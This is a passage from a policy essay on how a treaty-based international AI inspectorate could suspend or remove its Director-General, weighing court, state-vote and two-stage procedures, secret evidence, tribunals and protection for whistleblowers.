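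Without a limit, a state could leave before the judges ruled and never have to accept the result. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member that gave notice on the day it accused the head could leave after 365 days. Latvia's ban on its central bank governor lasted a week longer than that before the Court of Justice annulled it.

### Evidence that nobody wants to show

Much of the evidence against an inspector would probably come from intelligence agencies. When agencies share information, they often forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that the technical body might adopt such rules, and note that the ban may extend even to oversight bodies. Judges investigating the head could then learn that a decisive document exists but not be allowed to read it.

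Some national courts, including British and Canadian ones, partly solve the problem of secret evidence by hearing it in a closed session, where a lawyer with security clearance challenges it on behalf of the accused. The accused receives a summary, but she can't explain a message whose words she has never seen, and the cleared lawyer usually can't ask her about it. A treaty could allow secret evidence to support a short suspension but forbid a dismissal that rests mainly on evidence the head could not answer.

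Some government also has to decide which judges may see classified material. If the accusing state issues the security clearances, it can reject judges it distrusts, much as Latvia could hinder its central bank governor by withholding a clearance. To prevent this, the inspectorate's member states would have to clear the judges jointly, in advance, and for their full terms.

The chemical weapons organisation's staff regulations address this problem in a small way by requiring appeals to the ILO tribunal to respect the organisation's confidentiality policy. Bustani's case hardly tested this rule, because the American charges mainly concerned his management of the organisation rather than its inspectors' findings.

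Trager and colleagues' design reduces the problem by having national regulators inspect the companies and the international body certify the regulators. The head of that body then knows fewer secrets, so a charge of leaking them is less believable. But other members have to trust the American regulator to report on American companies and the Chinese regulator to report on Chinese ones, and governments that trusted each other that much would hardly need an inspectorate.

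### An honest inspector accused after a finding

Suppose an inspectorate has 100 member states. In the second year of her four-year term, its Director-General reports that a large member carried out a banned training run in a hidden data centre. A week later, that member alleges she sold its companies' secrets to a rival. The allegation is false, but the other governments don't know that.

| Procedure | Who can suspend her | Who sees the evidence | Who runs inspections meanwhile | Likely ending |
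|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court decides | The court | The judges and her lawyer | She does, unless the court suspends her | The case fails and she stays |
| States decide | Member states | Governments, as far as the accuser allows | An acting head the majority accepts | A vote within weeks, which could go either way |
| States decide and a tribunal reviews | Member states | Governments first, judges later | An acting head, then a successor | If she loses the vote, she wins in court and receives money |
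| Judges find the facts and states then decide | The judges | The judges and her lawyer; governments receive the findings | She does, or a deputy if the judges suspend her | The judges find no misconduct, so no vote takes place |

If a court decides, the accuser first has to persuade whichever body is allowed to bring a case, such as a council of member states. It then has to produce evidence. It has none, so it will probably plead secrecy, and the judges should rule against it as the Court of Justice ruled against Latvia. The Director-General keeps working and can defend her report on the data centre. The large member may respond by cutting its payments or giving notice that it will leave, which a court can do little about.

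A vote of member states would begin with a suspension, because governments can support one without declaring the head guilty. Her accuser can show different material to different governments in private, and she may never learn what they saw. Rivals of the state her report accuses are likely to defend her, because they want the report to stand. The outcome depends largely on the states aligned with neither side. Their abstentions protect her only if the treaty sets the voting threshold as a share of all members rather than of votes cast. Whatever the result, governments will have spent weeks discussing her conduct instead of the data centre.

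Scher and colleagues' consensus rule would end the same attack at once if the accuser were the United States, since China would refuse to recall an inspector who had just caught its rival. This would protect her well, but nobody would find out whether the allegation was true. Their draft also requires consensus for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so the United States could have stopped her from looking inside the data centre.

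Secret evidence creates a further difficulty for tribunal review after a dismissal. The defendant in an employment case is the organisation, not the state that made the accusation, and the inspectorate can't give the judges a document that the accuser showed only to a few friendly ambassadors. The judges would therefore probably set the dismissal aside for lack of evidence. By then a successor would be in office and would know that the previous head had been dismissed after inspecting the accusing state.

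In the two-stage procedure, governments can vote on removing the inspectorate's head only if the judges find that she sold the secrets. The accuser therefore has to bring its evidence to judges who will test it, and it gains little from private briefings. Khan's case shows that this arrangement can fail if the judges can't hear witnesses or if governments can replace the judges' findings with their own.

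Whether a court or a vote decides on removal, the inspectorate needs a deputy whom the treaty has already designated and who is not a national of the accusing state. The deputy should be required to finish open inspections, and the head's report should go ahead while she is suspended. Otherwise the large member gets most of what it wanted as soon as she is suspended, even if she later returns.

### Which tribunal could hear the case

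The ILO Administrative Tribunal already serves dozens of organisations, so no single government can easily close it, and it accepted Bustani's case. But its judges mostly review what an organisation has already decided, and they may send a case back when the facts are unclear. The tribunal could therefore review a dismissal, but it is poorly suited to establishing the facts beforehand. It also publishes its judgments, so a judgment about secret data centres would need careful editing. An inspectorate that chose this tribunal should state in the head's contract that she may use it, as UNESCO did in 1999.

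The UN Appeals Tribunal applies a lower standard of proof, which would make it easier to dismiss a head who had taken bribes. But the UN system covers only staff, so the treaty would have to extend it expressly to an elected head.

The International Court of Justice has more authority than either. It decides disputes between states, so a member could sue if others had dismissed the head unlawfully, but the head could not bring a case herself. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so both would have to agree to a specific clause in the treaty giving it jurisdiction. The court usually takes years to decide a full case, which would make it a poor choice for a question that needs an answer before a training run finishes.

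The Court of Justice of the European Union would have no power over a global AI treaty, but the treaty's founders could give another court a similar power to annul the suspension of the inspectorate's head.

A special panel created by the treaty could have what the existing courts lack, including judges with security clearances, hearings with witnesses and a six-month limit. Its weakness is that it depends on governments to appoint the judges. The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking appointments, and a member under investigation would have a stronger motive to do the same. The treaty could let judges stay until someone replaces them, and let an outside official fill any seat that members leave empty for a month. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already does this in many arbitrations.

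The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no tribunal. If two members disagree about whether one of them has broken the agreement, the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, helps to settle the dispute. That may be all the two governments would accept in a first agreement, but the Director-General would have no judge to appeal to if they agreed to remove her as part of a larger bargain.

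Having a special panel find the facts and letting the ILO tribunal hear any later complaints about procedure would combine the strengths of both. A second stage adds time, so the tribunal's review should not delay a removal once the panel has found serious misconduct.

### When the inspector really is corrupt

The procedures that protect the Director-General if the allegation is false may also protect her if she did sell the secrets, because nobody can set the rules according to whether she is guilty.

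A court might fail to remove her for the same reason it cleared her before. The large member may have recordings of the sale but refuse to produce them, because they would reveal how its agency listens to her calls. The judges would then have to leave a guilty woman in charge of other countries' secrets. Rimšēvičs returned to Latvia's central bank in much the same way, and two courts later found him guilty of bribery offences. Closed hearings make this failure less likely but don't rule it out, since an agency might show three judges with security clearance what it would never show 100 governments.

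A vote of states works much better in this version of the case, because governments can act on private warnings and could remove her within two months. Most of the damage would stop once she lost her access.

But an inspector's corruption can also suit a powerful state. Suppose she took money from the large member to overlook its data centre, and a smaller state found out. The large member would now defend her. On a 15-seat council where a recall takes ten votes, it would need only five allies to keep her in office. On Scher and colleagues' original Council, the United States or China could block the recall alone. A vote may therefore fail to remove an official whom a powerful state protects, even though it works quickly against one without such support. A court would do better in this case, because the smaller state would want to show its evidence and the large member would have no vote.

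Whether a court or the member states decide, someone has to discover the corruption first. The most likely witnesses work for the head and have reason to keep quiet. Just Security describes a 2025 survey of ICC staff in which most of those who had experienced harassment or abuse of authority said someone senior to them was responsible. Most never reported it because they feared retaliation, and none of those who did report it saw disciplinary action. The survey covered the whole court and concerned workplace conduct, not bribery, but inspectors who depend on the head for access to secret work would have at least as much to lose.

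Scher and colleagues' draft protects whistleblowers who report violations of the agreement and lets them report anonymously. But the Director-General leads the body that would run the international reporting channel. Staff with a complaint about her could go to a national government instead, but that government may be the one paying her, or a rival looking for a pretext to remove her. It would be safer for staff to complain to a separate investigator who reports to the judges.

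If member states vote to dismiss a guilty head without a proper hearing, a tribunal may later set the dismissal aside and order the organisation to pay her. They can avoid this by giving her a proper hearing, even when they feel sure she is guilty.

The two-stage procedure works against both kinds of corruption if the judges can suspend the head early. A suspension should require only sufficient indications of serious misconduct, and should end after six months unless the judges have made a finding. A head suspended on good evidence would lose access to secrets within days, and the six-month limit would reduce the harm to an innocent one. But even after the judges find that the head took a bribe, the large member can persuade its friends to stay away from the vote, and under an absolute majority rule 50 absent or abstaining states would keep her in office.

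To prevent this, the treaty could reverse the vote, so that a finding of serious misconduct would end the head's appointment after 30 days unless an absolute majority voted to keep her. The large member would then need 51 governments to vote openly for an inspector whom judges had found corrupt, and every abstention would count against her. States would have very little say in removing a guilty head, and some governments would call this removal by a court under another name. States could still show mercy, for instance to a head who broke a confidentiality rule to warn the public about a dangerous model.
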